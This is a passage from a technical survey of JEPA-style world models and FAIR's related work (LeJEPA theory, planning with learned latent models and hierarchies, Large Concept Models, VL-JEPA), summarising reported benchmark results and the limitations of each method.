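Preventing collapse does not ensure that the embeddings describe the world correctly. Suppose a scene has hidden variables $z$, such as positions and speeds, and a camera turns them into an image in some unknown way. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, asked when the encoder's output $h(z)$ matches those variables. David Klindt works at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and this paper too lists no one at FAIR. Their main theorem assumes that

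- the hidden variables are independent, change independently, and each follow a bell curve;
- the next state is $z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how alike neighboring states are;
- the embedding has as many numbers as there are hidden variables, and SIGReg has fully succeeded.

Under these conditions, an encoder that brings the embeddings of neighboring states as close together as possible must output $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, because any nonlinear distortion makes neighbors less alike. With $\rho = 0.9$, an embedding coordinate that tracks a hidden variable linearly has a correlation of 0.9 between neighboring states, but one that tracks its square has a correlation of only $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Each coordinate's loss is $2(1 - \text{correlation})$, so tracking the square raises it from 0.2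 to 0.38.

The proof needs only uncorrelated embeddings with variance 1, which VICReg also aims for, so it supports this whole family of losses and gives no reason to prefer SIGReg. The assumption that the world's hidden variables are Gaussian matters more. Klindt and colleagues prove that within the class of worlds they consider, no other distribution of hidden variables gives the linear guarantee. But the angle of a door that is usually either shut or wide open is not Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues reply that the variables a task depends on are often sums of many small influences, and such sums tend toward a Gaussian distribution.

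Real training also stops short of the optimum. If the loss is $\delta$ above its minimum and the table of covariances is $\varepsilon$ away from the ideal, the expected squared error is at most

$$D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.018$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.14. If the states are more alike, with $\rho = 0.99$, the same shortfalls give a bound of 1.93. Two hidden variables have a total variance of 2, so this bound guarantees almost nothing. Neighboring video frames are usually very alike, so training on frames that are further apart may work better.

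Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with a rotated copy of the true state works as well as planning with the state itself, provided that the cost does not change under rotation. Straight-line distance to a goal embedding, which LeWorldModel uses, meets that condition if the same encoder processes the goal, but the sum of absolute differences, which RoboJEPA's planner uses, does not. A rule about one variable, such as a limit on the gripper's height, also fails the condition, so using one requires first working out which combination of the learned numbers represents height.

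*DSReg* (2026) addresses this gap. An isotropic Gaussian looks the same after any rotation, so no test of the embeddings' distribution can separate variables that a rotation has mixed. Actions may supply the missing information. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that a JEPA that receives actions can recover each hidden variable separately, up to their order and a reversible rescaling of each, if the actions change the world's behavior in varied enough ways. The proof also requires every observation to reveal the full state, which does not happen when, for example, a box hides a cup from the camera.

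### Objections to the Gaussian target

In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania tested whether SIGReg enforces its own target. They built batches of 256 embeddings, each with 64 dimensions, then confined them to fewer dimensions and adjusted them to minimize the SIGReg penalty. Every batch that used only 48 dimensions passed the SIGReg test, as did 90% of those that used only 32. These embeddings had partially collapsed, which the penalty is supposed to prevent.

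Using more directions did not help because sampling noise hid the collapse. If the embeddings fill only $r$ of $d$ dimensions, their variance differs between directions by an amount of size $2(d-r)/(r(d+2))$, which is about 0.010 for $r = 48$ and $d = 64$. Random sampling alone produces differences of about 2 divided by the batch size, or 0.008 for 256 images, so the test can barely distinguish collapse from noise. With 1,024 images the noise falls to 0.002 and the collapse becomes detectable. Das and Chaudhari chose these batches so that the test would miss the collapse, but they also found that the embeddings of encoders trained with LeJEPA fill far fewer dimensions than they should.

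They also argue that the isotropic Gaussian is the wrong target. In that distribution, an embedding's length is independent of its direction, but LeJEPA's other term penalizes disagreement between crops in proportion to the square of the length. Suppose the penalties for two images are 1 and 3 at length 1, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. Giving the second, more ambiguous image the longer embedding makes the total penalty $1 \times 1 + 4 \times 3 = 13$, while giving it the shorter one makes the total $4 \times 1 + 1 \times 3 = 7$. Training therefore shortens the embeddings of ambiguous images, which often lie between two categories, and SIGReg opposes this. Das and Chaudhari think this conflict explains why LeJEPA's accuracy on a 100-category subset of ImageNet varied by up to 7.7 points with $\lambda$.

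Their replacement, PolarReg, matches the lengths of embeddings and the angles between them to those of a Gaussian, but lets length depend on direction. On the 100-category subset, SIGReg reached 78.9% and PolarReg reached 81.0%, while a stricter version that also made length independent of direction reached 80.0%. On the full ImageNet, PolarReg matched LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data and ended 1.8 points higher. These are all tests of image recognition, where a short embedding can usefully indicate uncertainty. The same property might mislead a planner that measures distance to a goal, because the embeddings of two ambiguous scenes would be close together even if the scenes were different.

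## How well planning in learned world models works

LeCun's agent needs an encoder that keeps useful information, but it must also find good actions by searching through the world model's predictions. Since late 2024, LeCun and colleagues at FAIR, New York University and elsewhere have tested when that search succeeds, mostly in simulators, where they can change one thing at a time.

### Planning on frozen features

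A simple way to avoid collapse is to use an existing encoder without changing it. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) freezes DINOv2, Meta's image encoder, and trains a predictor of about 19 million parameters to forecast how an action changes the representation of every image patch. The predictor learns from recorded movements, most of them random, without rewards. The planner then uses the cross-entropy method to find actions whose predicted result is close to a goal image.

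Zhou and colleagues compared DINO-WM with three world models from reinforcement learning, which normally learn from a reward, a score for doing the task well. DreamerV3 predicts future states and rewards and trains a policy on those predictions. TD-MPC2 plans a few steps ahead and adds a learned estimate of the reward after that. IRIS predicts images as sequences of tokens, much as a language model predicts text. The researchers trained all three on the same recordings without rewards, then planned with each.

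The first four columns of the table give the share of 50 trials that succeeded. The last two measure how far a rope or a pile of particles ended up from its goal shape over 10 trials, so lower is better.

| Model | Maze | Two rooms | Arm pose | Push-T | Rope | Particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| DINO-WM with one vector per image | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
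| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% | 2.49 | 1.05 |
| IRIS | 74% | 4% | 18% | 32% | 1.11 | 0.37 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.52 | 1.21 |

DreamerV3 was as good as DINO-WM at navigation, but DINO-WM was much better at matching an exact pose and at pushing objects. TD-MPC2's scores of zero are weak evidence about the method, because it relies on rewards to shape its representation and had none. The comparison tests which models remain useful without rewards, so it doesn't show which is best when a designer can supply one. Zhou and colleagues grant that models trained with rewards can produce powerful policies for a single task, but such models need retraining for each new task, while DINO-WM needs only a new goal image.

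Success on Push-T fell from 90% to 44% when a single vector for the whole image replaced a separate representation for each patch, probably because the single vector lost the block's exact position. Success on this task also rose with more data, from 8% with 200 recordings to 48% with 1,000 and 92% with 18,500.

Gradient descent, which the 2022 blueprint treats as the natural way to improve a plan, succeeded on only 28% of Push-T trials when the agent carried out its whole plan without replanning. The cross-entropy method succeeded on 86% under the same conditions. Replanning raised the cross-entropy method's success rate to 90% on Push-T and from 74% to 96% on the two-room task. A single search with 100 candidates and 10 rounds took 53 seconds.

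In late 2025, Basile Terver, LeCun and colleagues compared many more designs of this kind in a study the FAIR team calls JEPA-WM. Zhu and colleagues started from the study's best configuration when building their driving model. They report that this configuration combined a large frozen DINOv3 encoder with a predictor that receives the action at every layer and tracks the relative positions of patches. Training the predictor on its own multi-step predictions was optional. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, concludes from the same study that a JEPA supports planning because it takes actions as input and predicts representations instead of pixels.

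DINOv3 did better in that study than V-JEPA 2, FAIR's video JEPA. Zhu and colleagues suggest this may be because DINOv3 represents each patch in detail. The study therefore supports LeCun's case for predicting in latent space more than his case for learning the encoder with a JEPA. But freezing an encoder is not always best. *LeWAM* (2026) trains an encoder, a world model and a policy together. Its planner had an average success rate of 91.5% over four simulated tasks, compared with 82.7% with a frozen DINOv2 encoder that gave one vector per image. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that using a single vector per image removes much of DINOv2's advantage.

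### Planning against trained policies

Searching for actions takes extra computation, so it matters what a planner can do that a trained policy cannot. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested planning with PLDM, a JEPA world model that learns its own encoder, against five methods that train a policy and act without search. They built 23 reward-free datasets of varying size and quality for two simulated navigation problems.

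In one task, a dot has to move from one room to another through a door. The table gives success rates after training on 3 million steps of good recordings, and after training on the same amount of data in which the dot never goes through the door.

| Method | Good recordings | None through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
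| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM (planning) | 79.6% | 34.4% |

With good data, the planner, PLDM, came last. Sobal and colleagues think this is because it learns only how the world responds to actions and gains little from seeing skilled behavior. PLDM had an advantage when the data was worse. It learned from short or aimless recordings on which most of the policies failed, and it still succeeded almost half the time with only a few thousand steps of data. HILP also did well with poor recordings but needed far more of them.

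The planner, PLDM, had its clearest advantage in mazes it had not seen. Every method reached 100% success in a fixed maze, but when the researchers trained on a handful of layouts and tested on new ones, PLDM generalized from as few as five layouts and the others failed. A policy learns which way to go from each place, which is wrong once the walls move, while a world model learns what happens when the ball hits a wall, which is the same in any maze.

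Planning also made it easy to change the task. Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of the objective so that the agent moved away from a state instead of toward it, which let it escape a pursuer without retraining. PLDM kept farther from the pursuer than HILP did. But PLDM was about 100 times slower than the policies, and all the tests were simple navigation tasks seen from above.

Search can also improve on a good policy. In one environment, LeWAM's policy succeeded 82.7% of the time on its own, and searching through the world model raised this to 97.3%.

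### Why plans fail

Prediction errors grow with the length of a plan. Suppose that a world model misplaces the gripper by 1 cm at each step and makes the errors it already has 10% larger. After $H$ steps, the error in centimeters is

$$e_H = 1 + 1.1 + 1.1^2 + \dots + 1.1^{H-1} = \frac{1.1^H - 1}{0.1}$$

The accumulated error is 1 cm after one step, 11 cm after 8 and 36 cm after 16. Taking a new camera image after each action removes this error, but it does not help the agent choose its first action if that choice depends on where the gripper will be 16 steps later. Planners therefore tend to look only a short way ahead. Zholus and colleagues planned either one or five steps ahead for their four tasks in a kitchen simulator.

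A planner can also fail when its predictions are perfect. Suppose an agent on a grid has a goal two squares above it. A wall fills the row in between, and its only door is five squares to the right. The shortest route takes 12 moves, with five right, two up and five left. The straight-line distance to the goal starts at 2, rises to $\sqrt{5^2 + 2^2} \approx 5.4$ when the agent reaches the door's column, and does not fall below 2 until the eleventh move. A planner that minimizes this distance and looks ahead ten moves or fewer can do no better than stand still.

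Distances in latent space need not match physical distances, but they can mislead a planner in the same way. Zhang and colleagues measured latent distances in the ant maze and found that, in the lowest level of their model, nearly all positions away from the goal were about equally far from it. A planner using gradient descent therefore had almost no gradient to follow until it was close to the goal.

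Planning can fail because the search misses a good plan or because the objective gives a bad plan the better score. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) distinguishes these failures, and its example of bad scoring is a simulated robot that has to open a door. Matoses Gimenez and colleagues found a search failure. With a hand-written label for every skill, their planner succeeded in over 90% of block-rearranging tasks that needed up to six skills. Beyond six, the world model was still accurate enough, but the planner could not find the right sequence.

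### Making distance count steps

The maze problem goes away if distance means the number of moves still needed. In the grid example, that number starts at 12 and falls by one with each move along the shortest path, so a planner that looks only one move ahead will reach the door.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, trained encoders to make latent distance behave like this. If the agent needs $n$ steps to get from state $s$ to goal $g$, the target is

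$$\|\mathrm{Enc}(s) - \mathrm{Enc}(g)\| \approx 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that distant steps count for a little less. Reinforcement learning calls the negative of this quantity a value function. The data contained no step counts, only random movements. Training instead made the distance from each state equal to 1 plus $\gamma$ times the distance from the state that followed it, and leaned toward the shortest route in the data.

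Destrade and colleagues tested the result in two rooms separated by a randomly placed wall and door, once with small steps and once with larger ones, and in small mazes with unseen layouts. A standard JEPA with a VICReg-style regularizer succeeded in 55% of trials with small steps, 89% with larger steps and 54% in the mazes. Their best version succeeded in 71%, 96% and 63%. A JEPA with a slowly updated target encoder, the safeguard that I-JEPA uses, succeeded in only 46%, 43% and 4%. The best version's gain over the standard JEPA in the mazes is about seven of 80 trials, so it could partly be luck. Its gain with small steps, measured over 200 trials, is more convincing.

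Destrade and colleagues' best version used a quasi-distance, which can differ with the direction of travel. With ordinary distance, the encoder did slightly worse than the standard JEPA in the mazes, succeeding 49% of the time. They trained the best version's encoder on the step-counting target alone and added the predictor afterward. When they also trained the encoder on prediction, success fell in all three tests. This is some evidence against the idea that prediction alone teaches an agent what it needs to plan, though they expect prediction to be more robust in worlds with random events.

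The method works poorly when the goal is far away. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, moving from two steps away to one step away lowers the distance by 0.9, while moving from 41 steps away to 40 lowers it by only 0.015. Small errors in the encoder can easily hide a difference of that size. Destrade and colleagues suggest a hierarchy of representation spaces, with upper levels covering longer distances.

The encoder can also leave out information the goal depends on. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) note that success in moving an object depends on its position and orientation, but latent distance may reflect something else. Their method for reshaping the latent space, SCALE, beat LeWorldModel on manipulation and navigation tasks with several kinds of planner. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*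 (2026) describes "physical representation laziness", in which SIGReg prevents collapse but the encoder still omits physical quantities. Also training the encoder to predict those quantities, the partial remedy LeCun proposed in 2022, improved planning, particularly with little data.

### Planning at several levels

LeCun's answer to long tasks in the 2022 blueprint was hierarchy, in which an upper level plans coarsely and sets conditions for the level below. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from FAIR and three universities and institutes, reports the first test of this idea on a real robot with a JEPA. The system, HWM, has two predictors that share one latent space. The lower predictor works with single movements. The upper one works with macro-actions, each a short list of numbers that a network learns as a summary of up to a few seconds of movement. One planning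 cycle goes as follows:

1. The upper planner searches for macro-actions whose predicted end state is close to the goal image.
2. The upper predictor's first predicted state becomes the subgoal.
3. The lower planner searches for movements that reach the subgoal.
4. The robot carries out the first movement or movements, takes a new image, and both planners start again.

The lower predictor needs up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead, while the upper one needs one. The researchers found that the lower predictor was more accurate up to about one second ahead and the upper one beyond about 1.5 seconds. Similarly, in the earlier example, a model that jumps straight to the end with an error of 15 cm would be less accurate than the step-by-step model at 8 steps (11 cm) and more accurate at 12 steps (21 cm).

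The team gave Franka arms one goal image per task, without the intermediate photographs that V-JEPA 2-AC had needed. They ran 50 trials for each object and 35 with drawers. For comparison, they tested Octo and two vision-language-action models from Physical Intelligence, which received their goals in words.

| Method | Pick up and place the cup | Pick up and place the box | Open or close a drawer |
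|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, one level | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with HWM | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Octo | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| π0-FAST-DROID | 52% | 18% | – |
| π0.5-DROID | 68% | 36% | – |

The increase from 0% to 70% is the best evidence so far for the blueprint's hierarchy, since both versions used the same kind of model and training data for the lower level. The result is also close to the 80% and 65% that V-JEPA 2-AC reached when a person supplied photographs as subgoals, so the upper planner largely replaced that person.

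The comparison with imitation is fairer than the one in the V-JEPA 2 paper, because π0.5 is a much more recent model than Octo. HWM matched π0.5 on the cup and beat it on the box, with about 77 times less training data. But the 50 trials were five repeats of each of ten arrangements, and repeats usually had the same result, so they are weaker evidence than 50 independent trials. HWM also received its goals as photographs, which show exactly where the object should go, while π0.5 received sentences, which usually do not.

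In simulation, hierarchy helped more on longer tasks. The team added the upper level to DINO-WM on Push-T, with goals taken from 25 to 75 steps ahead, and to PLDM in mazes with unseen layouts. HIQL, also in the table, trains one policy to set subgoals and another to reach them.

| Task | HIQL | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, 25 steps | 55% | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 30% | 55% | 78% |
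| Push-T, 75 steps | 20% | 17% | 61% |
| Maze, 5 to 8 squares | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, 9 to 12 squares | 73% | 84% | 95% |
| Maze, 13 to 16 squares | 48% | 44% | 83% |

Making the one-level model larger did not close the gap. Success on the longest mazes fell from 83% to 37% when the upper planner had to search over the full list of movements in each stretch instead of a summary. Two-level planning also reached the same success on Push-T with up to three times less computation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) later gave LeWorldModel an upper level modeled on HWM's.

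Even with two levels of planning, success falls as tasks get longer. HWM plans strictly from the top down, whereas LeCun wanted the levels to determine the plan jointly. The team lists feedback from the lower planner as future work. It attributes most of the robot's failures to misjudged depth and near misses, and suspects that coarse subgoals lose detail the gripper needs.

H-JEPA, which Zhang and colleagues built later in 2026, gives each level its own latent space. On the ant maze, three levels with separate spaces succeeded nearly twice as often as three levels that shared one, but separate spaces made little difference in the four-room maze and on Push-T. To test how much of the hierarchy's gain came only from measuring distance in a more abstract space, Zhang and colleagues had the lowest level of the three-level model plan alone and scored its plans in the top level's space. This gave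 22% success, against 18% for an ordinary one-level model and 73% for the full hierarchy, so most of the gain also needed the subgoals.

Subgoals help because they are near enough for distance to be a reliable guide. Along recorded expert routes, the distance to the final goal often stalled or rose. Zhang and colleagues measured how consistently distance fell along these routes, with 1 meaning that it fell at every step. In the four simulated environments, distance to the final goal scored between 0.48 and 0.75, and distance to the next subgoal scored between 0.89 and 1.00.

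### Changes of scene

New arrangements of familiar parts cause world models little trouble, as the maze results show. When Zhou and colleagues moved the wall and door to new positions, DINO-WM succeeded 82% of the time and DreamerV3 76%. New objects are much harder. After training on blocks of four shapes, DINO-WM pushed blocks of two unseen shapes into place only 34% of the time, though this was the best result of any model tested. Zhou and colleagues think the models could not infer from the image how an unfamiliar block would move.

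Training can fail altogether when the background changes between recordings. Zhang and colleagues found this when they moved from simulators with a fixed camera to the Droid robot recordings, which vary in room, lighting and objects. An encoder that represented only which room the robot is in would make perfect predictions, because the room does not change during a recording. Its embeddings would also vary across the batch, so SIGReg would detect no collapse. But every action would lead to the same predicted state, leaving the planner no basis for choosing between actions. Without a remedy, both the one-level and the hierarchical planner scored zero on how closely their planned paths followed the expert's.

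The remedy was to train a second network to infer, from two consecutive representations, which action the robot took between them. This is impossible if the encoder records only the room. PLDM already used such a loss term. With this term, the models planned well on Droid, and a second level improved them further. LeWorldModel's two-part loss, prediction plus SIGReg, is therefore not enough for varied scenes. Differences between recordings made up 75% of the variation in the embeddings on Droid but only 28% in the simulated cube task, which may be why earlier tests in simulators did not reveal the problem.

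The added term encourages the encoder to represent whatever the robot's own actions change. It does not encourage it to track a person walking past, because that person's movements carry no information about what the robot did.

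## Large Concept Models: predicting sentences instead of tokens

FAIR also applied the idea of predicting representations instead of raw data to text. In December 2024, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, described a language model that predicts a vector for the next sentence instead of the next token. They call this vector a concept. A speaker preparing a talk works out a sequence of ideas before choosing most of the words, and they expected a model that works with whole ideas to write more coherent long texts.

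A Large Concept Model (LCM) generates text as follows:

1. A program splits the input into sentences and breaks up any that are longer than 200 characters.
2. An encoder called SONAR turns each sentence into one vector of 1,024 numbers.
3. The LCM, a transformer, takes the sequence of vectors and predicts the next one.
4. SONAR's decoder turns the predicted vector into a sentence, in any of 200 languages.

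Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the LCM predicts a vector close to that of the sentence "End of text." The LCM never handles words. FAIR trained its largest LCM on 2.7 trillion tokens in 142.4 billion sentences, or about 19 tokens per sentence. The LCM's sequences are therefore about 19 times shorter than a token model's, which saves computation on long texts because the computation a transformer needs for attention grows with the square of the sequence length.

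### SONAR

Meta researchers released SONAR in 2023. They trained an encoder and a decoder together, mainly to translate between English and 200 languages. The encoder turns each sentence into a single vector, which is the only information the decoder gets about that sentence. Another part of the loss pulled the vectors of translations together, so "The cat is asleep" and "Le chat dort" end up close together. Later encoders map speech in 76 languages into the same space.

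The LCM team kept SONAR frozen. Because SONAR's decoder has to rebuild each sentence from its vector, SONAR cannot collapse and has to keep most of the detail in a sentence, unlike a JEPA's encoder. Barrault and colleagues note that their model resembles JEPA, but that JEPA is mostly about learning a good space, while their model predicts within an existing one.

### Regression and diffusion

The simplest version of the LCM, Base-LCM, minimizes the squared distance between its prediction and the real next vector:

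$$L = \|f(x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}) - x_n\|^2$$

As with the car at the fork, the best prediction under this loss is the average of all plausible continuations. The average of the vectors for "She accepted the offer" and "She turned it down" may not correspond to any sensible sentence.

The team's main remedy was diffusion, as in video generators. During training, a program mixes the vector $x$ of the real next sentence with random noise $\epsilon$, and the model has to recover $x$ from the mixture and the preceding sentences:

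$$x^t = \alpha_t\, x + \sigma_t\, \epsilon, \qquad \alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$$

The model generates a sentence by starting from pure noise and removing it over 40 steps, and different starting noise leads to different sentences. Suppose a single number $x$ represents the next sentence, with +1 for accepting an offer and −1 for refusing it, both equally likely. The best guess at $x$ from its noisy value $x^t$ is then $\tanh(\alpha_t x^t / \sigma_t^2)$. At an early step with $\alpha_t = 0.3$, a noisy value of 0.5 gives a guess of 0.16, close to the average of 0. At a later step with $\alpha_t = 0.9$, the same value gives 0.98, close to the +1 that represents acceptance.

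The team built two diffusion models. The One-Tower model reads the preceding sentences and removes the noise with a single 32-layer transformer. The Two-Tower model reads the preceding sentences with a 5-layer network and removes the noise with a separate 13-layer one. A third approach rounds each vector to a combination of entries from 64 learned tables and predicts the entries one table at a time.

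Each of these models had about 1.6 billion parameters and trained on the same educational web pages. For comparison, the team trained a token model with 1.4 billion parameters on those pages. It then trained all the models to write stories. The first two columns of the table give the distance between the predicted vector and the real one on a set of short stories, before and after decoding the prediction into text and encoding it again. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference text's wording a model reproduces in the same order. An automatic classifier rated coherence from 0 to 1.

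| Model | Distance | Distance after decoding | ROUGE-L | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM (regression) | 0.177 | 0.237 | 23.7 | 0.48 |
| Quantized, best version | 0.236 | 0.237 | 30.9 | 0.85 |
| One-Tower diffusion | 0.236 | 0.236 | 33.4 | 0.97 |
| Two-Tower diffusion | 0.233 | 0.231 | 33.6 | 0.94 |
| Token model | – | – | 34.9 | 0.98 |

Base-LCM's predictions were closest to the real vectors but lost that advantage once the decoder turned them into sentences, as one would expect if they were averages. Diffusion fixed most of the problem. The token model still did slightly better than both diffusion models, with fewer parameters.

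### Summaries and languages

The team scaled the Two-Tower model to 7 billion parameters because it needs less memory than the One-Tower model on long texts. After pre-training, they trained it to follow instructions. They then compared it with Gemma, Mistral and Llama 3.1, which are token models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and with T5-3B, a smaller model trained separately for each summarization dataset. The table covers two collections of news articles, CNN DailyMail and XSum. Three classifiers scored the XSum summaries on fluency, on whether the article supports them and on whether they capture its main ideas.

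| | CNN DailyMail, ROUGE-L | XSum, ROUGE-L | XSum, fluency | XSum, support | XSum, main ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCM | 36.5 | 23.7 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Mistral | 36.1 | 21.2 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 35.0 | 20.4 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Gemma | 31.1 | 18.2 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| T5-3B | 37.6 | 17.1 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Human summaries | 100 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

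The LCM matched the reference wording better than the general-purpose token models did, but it scored lowest on all three classifiers. Barrault and colleagues suspect that the classifiers favor text written by language models, since human summaries sometimes score low too. That is plausible for support, where the LCM and the human summaries scored about the same, but it cannot explain the fluency scores on XSum, where the human summaries scored 0.99.

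The LCM was weaker on longer texts, which were supposed to be its strength. When summarizing documents of about 5,000 words to 5% of their length, it scored 26.9 on ROUGE-L, slightly ahead of Gemma and Mistral but far behind Llama 3.1's 37.7. The team suggests that Llama 3.1 may have seen some of the test data in training, or that the other two token models struggle with long inputs. When expanding a short CNN DailyMail summary into an article, the LCM scored 0.47 for fluency, while the token models scored between 0.84 and 0.96.

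The LCM's strongest results came in languages missing from its training data, which was entirely in English. It could summarize articles in other languages because SONAR encoded the articles and decoded the summaries. On XLSum, a collection of news summaries in many languages, it scored above 20 in Burmese, Hausa and Welsh and 30.4 in Vietnamese. On the six languages in the test that both models officially support, it averaged 20.2 against 19.7 for Llama 3.1, but that lead comes entirely from English. On the other five, both averaged about 19.5, which is notable because Llama 3.1 was trained on those languages. The result also depended on SONAR, whose translation training supplied the knowledge of all 200 languages.

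### Fragile vectors and long sentences

A small error in a predicted vector can change the decoded sentence completely. To measure this, Barrault and colleagues added nine levels of noise to the SONAR vectors of 50 million pieces of text, decoded the results and compared them with the originals. They called a text fragile if the decoded version had little in common with the original. The most fragile 5% were mainly links, references, identification numbers, other figures and text that mixes languages. A token model can copy a phone number digit by digit, but an LCM has to predict one vector that encodes all the digits, and a slight error may produce a different number. The team warns that this could make the LCM's statements less factual.

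Long sentences are also fragile, and those over 250 characters are extremely hard for both SONAR and the LCM. Splitting them does not always help, because a badly cut piece can be more fragile than the whole sentence. Training the decoder on noisy vectors helped. Its score for how closely it reproduced web-text sentences from unaltered vectors rose from 75.7 to 87.5 out of 100.

Predicting sentences is also a harder learning problem than predicting tokens. A token model has a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, each of which appears many times in training, while most sentences appear only once in a large collection of text. A token model also learns to rank the right token above the wrong ones, which Barrault and colleagues think is important for mathematics and code. Their diffusion model doesn't learn such a ranking and can't compute a sentence's probability.

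### Work since 2024

The most direct outside test came from a Russian-led group. Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, retrained FAIR's models with the official code on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and compared them with a token model and a design of their own. SONAR-LLM also predicts a sentence vector, but its loss depends on the words. The frozen SONAR decoder takes the predicted vector $\hat e_t$ and assigns a probability to each token $w_i$ of the real next sentence:

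$$L = -\sum_i \log p(w_i \mid \hat e_t, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

An error in the vector therefore counts only if it makes the correct words less likely. GPT-4o graded stories written by the largest models, which had the same depth and width as a token model with 900 million parameters.

| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Coherence | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token model | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
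| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Diffusion LCM | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Regression LCM | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Here the diffusion LCM trailed the token model by much more than in FAIR's tests. Dragunov and colleagues used smaller models and much less text, so the larger gap may be partly because diffusion needs more data. Like FAIR, they found that regression was the worst option and that a token model of similar size wrote better.

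They also found the weakness with numbers. SONAR-LLM correctly retrieved a number from a long text 21.6% of the time with the decoder frozen and 41% of the time when the decoder was trained too. They estimated that SONAR-LLM needs less computation than a token model only for texts longer than about 4,096 tokens, assuming sentences of 60 tokens, about three times the average in FAIR's data. FAIR's estimate was more favorable to sentence-level models, with token models needing less computation only when sentences are shorter than about 10 tokens, but it ignored the optimizations that developers normally use.

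Other researchers have extended the sentence space to vision. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* describes V-SONAR, which maps the output of an existing vision encoder into SONAR's space. V-SONAR builds on OmniSONAR, a 2026 successor to SONAR that supports 1,500 written languages. With OmniSONAR's decoder, it scored 39.0 on PE-Video, a video captioning test, against 30.0 for the best earlier model. V-SONAR also let an LCM trained only on English text respond to video input without further training, which gives some support to the LCM team's bet on a shared space for all kinds of input.

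*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) takes a less radical approach. Its model, ConceptLM, keeps the tokens and adds layers that predict a coarser unit covering several of them. In one comparison the extra layers raised the average benchmark score by only 0.2 to 0.8 points, but the advantage in predicting text grew with the length of the training sequences. FAIR's Coconut, which lets a token model reason in continuous thoughts, also writes its final answer in tokens.

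### VL-JEPA

FAIR returned to predicting the meaning of text in December 2025, this time with a JEPA that answers questions about images and video. In *VL-JEPA*, Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2025) argue that training an ordinary vision-language model goes partly toward word choices that do not affect whether an answer is correct. Asked what happens if someone flips a light switch down, "the lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both right but share no words. A text encoder can give them similar embeddings, so one prediction serves for both. This does not help when the plausible answers differ in meaning, as when predicting whether a coin will land heads or tails, and VL-JEPA has no latent variable or diffusion process to represent such alternatives.

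The model has four parts. A frozen V-JEPA 2 encodes the video, and a predictor made from the last eight layers of a small Llama model combines the result with the question. The predictor outputs an embedding of the answer, which is compared during training with the output of a text encoder. After the main training, a small decoder turns embeddings into words, but only when text is needed. Unlike SONAR in the LCM, the text encoder is trained along with the predictor. To prevent collapse, Chen and colleagues used InfoNCE because it is well established in this field, although it is the kind of contrastive loss that LeCun had argued against. They left VICReg and SIGReg for future work.

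The best evidence for predicting embeddings comes from a controlled comparison in which Chen and colleagues trained VL-JEPA and a standard token-predicting model with the same vision encoder, data, batch size and number of steps. VL-JEPA did better at captioning and classification with about half as many trainable parameters. Because the two models differed only in the prediction target and the components that go with it, the comparison supports LeCun's case more directly than the LCM's results do.

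VL-JEPA also needs less decoding on live video, such as the feed from smart glasses. It produces embeddings as frames arrive, and a program calls the decoder only when the embeddings change noticeably. A standard model has to write out text before anyone can tell whether its answer has changed. Decoding selectively cut the number of decoding operations by a factor of about 2.85, with captions about as good as those from decoding at regular intervals.

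VL-JEPA had a higher average than image-and-text encoders such as Meta's Perception Encoder on eight video classification tests (52.5% to 44.7%), after training on 3.3 billion samples instead of 86 billion. It was far ahead on Epic-Kitchens-100 (21.8% to 6.4%) but behind on Kinetics-400 (64.8% to 76.4%). Its video training used descriptions of instructional videos, which may explain its strength on cooking. On four question-answering tests, it performed about as well as InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, but those models date from 2023.

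### Overlap with the 2022 blueprint

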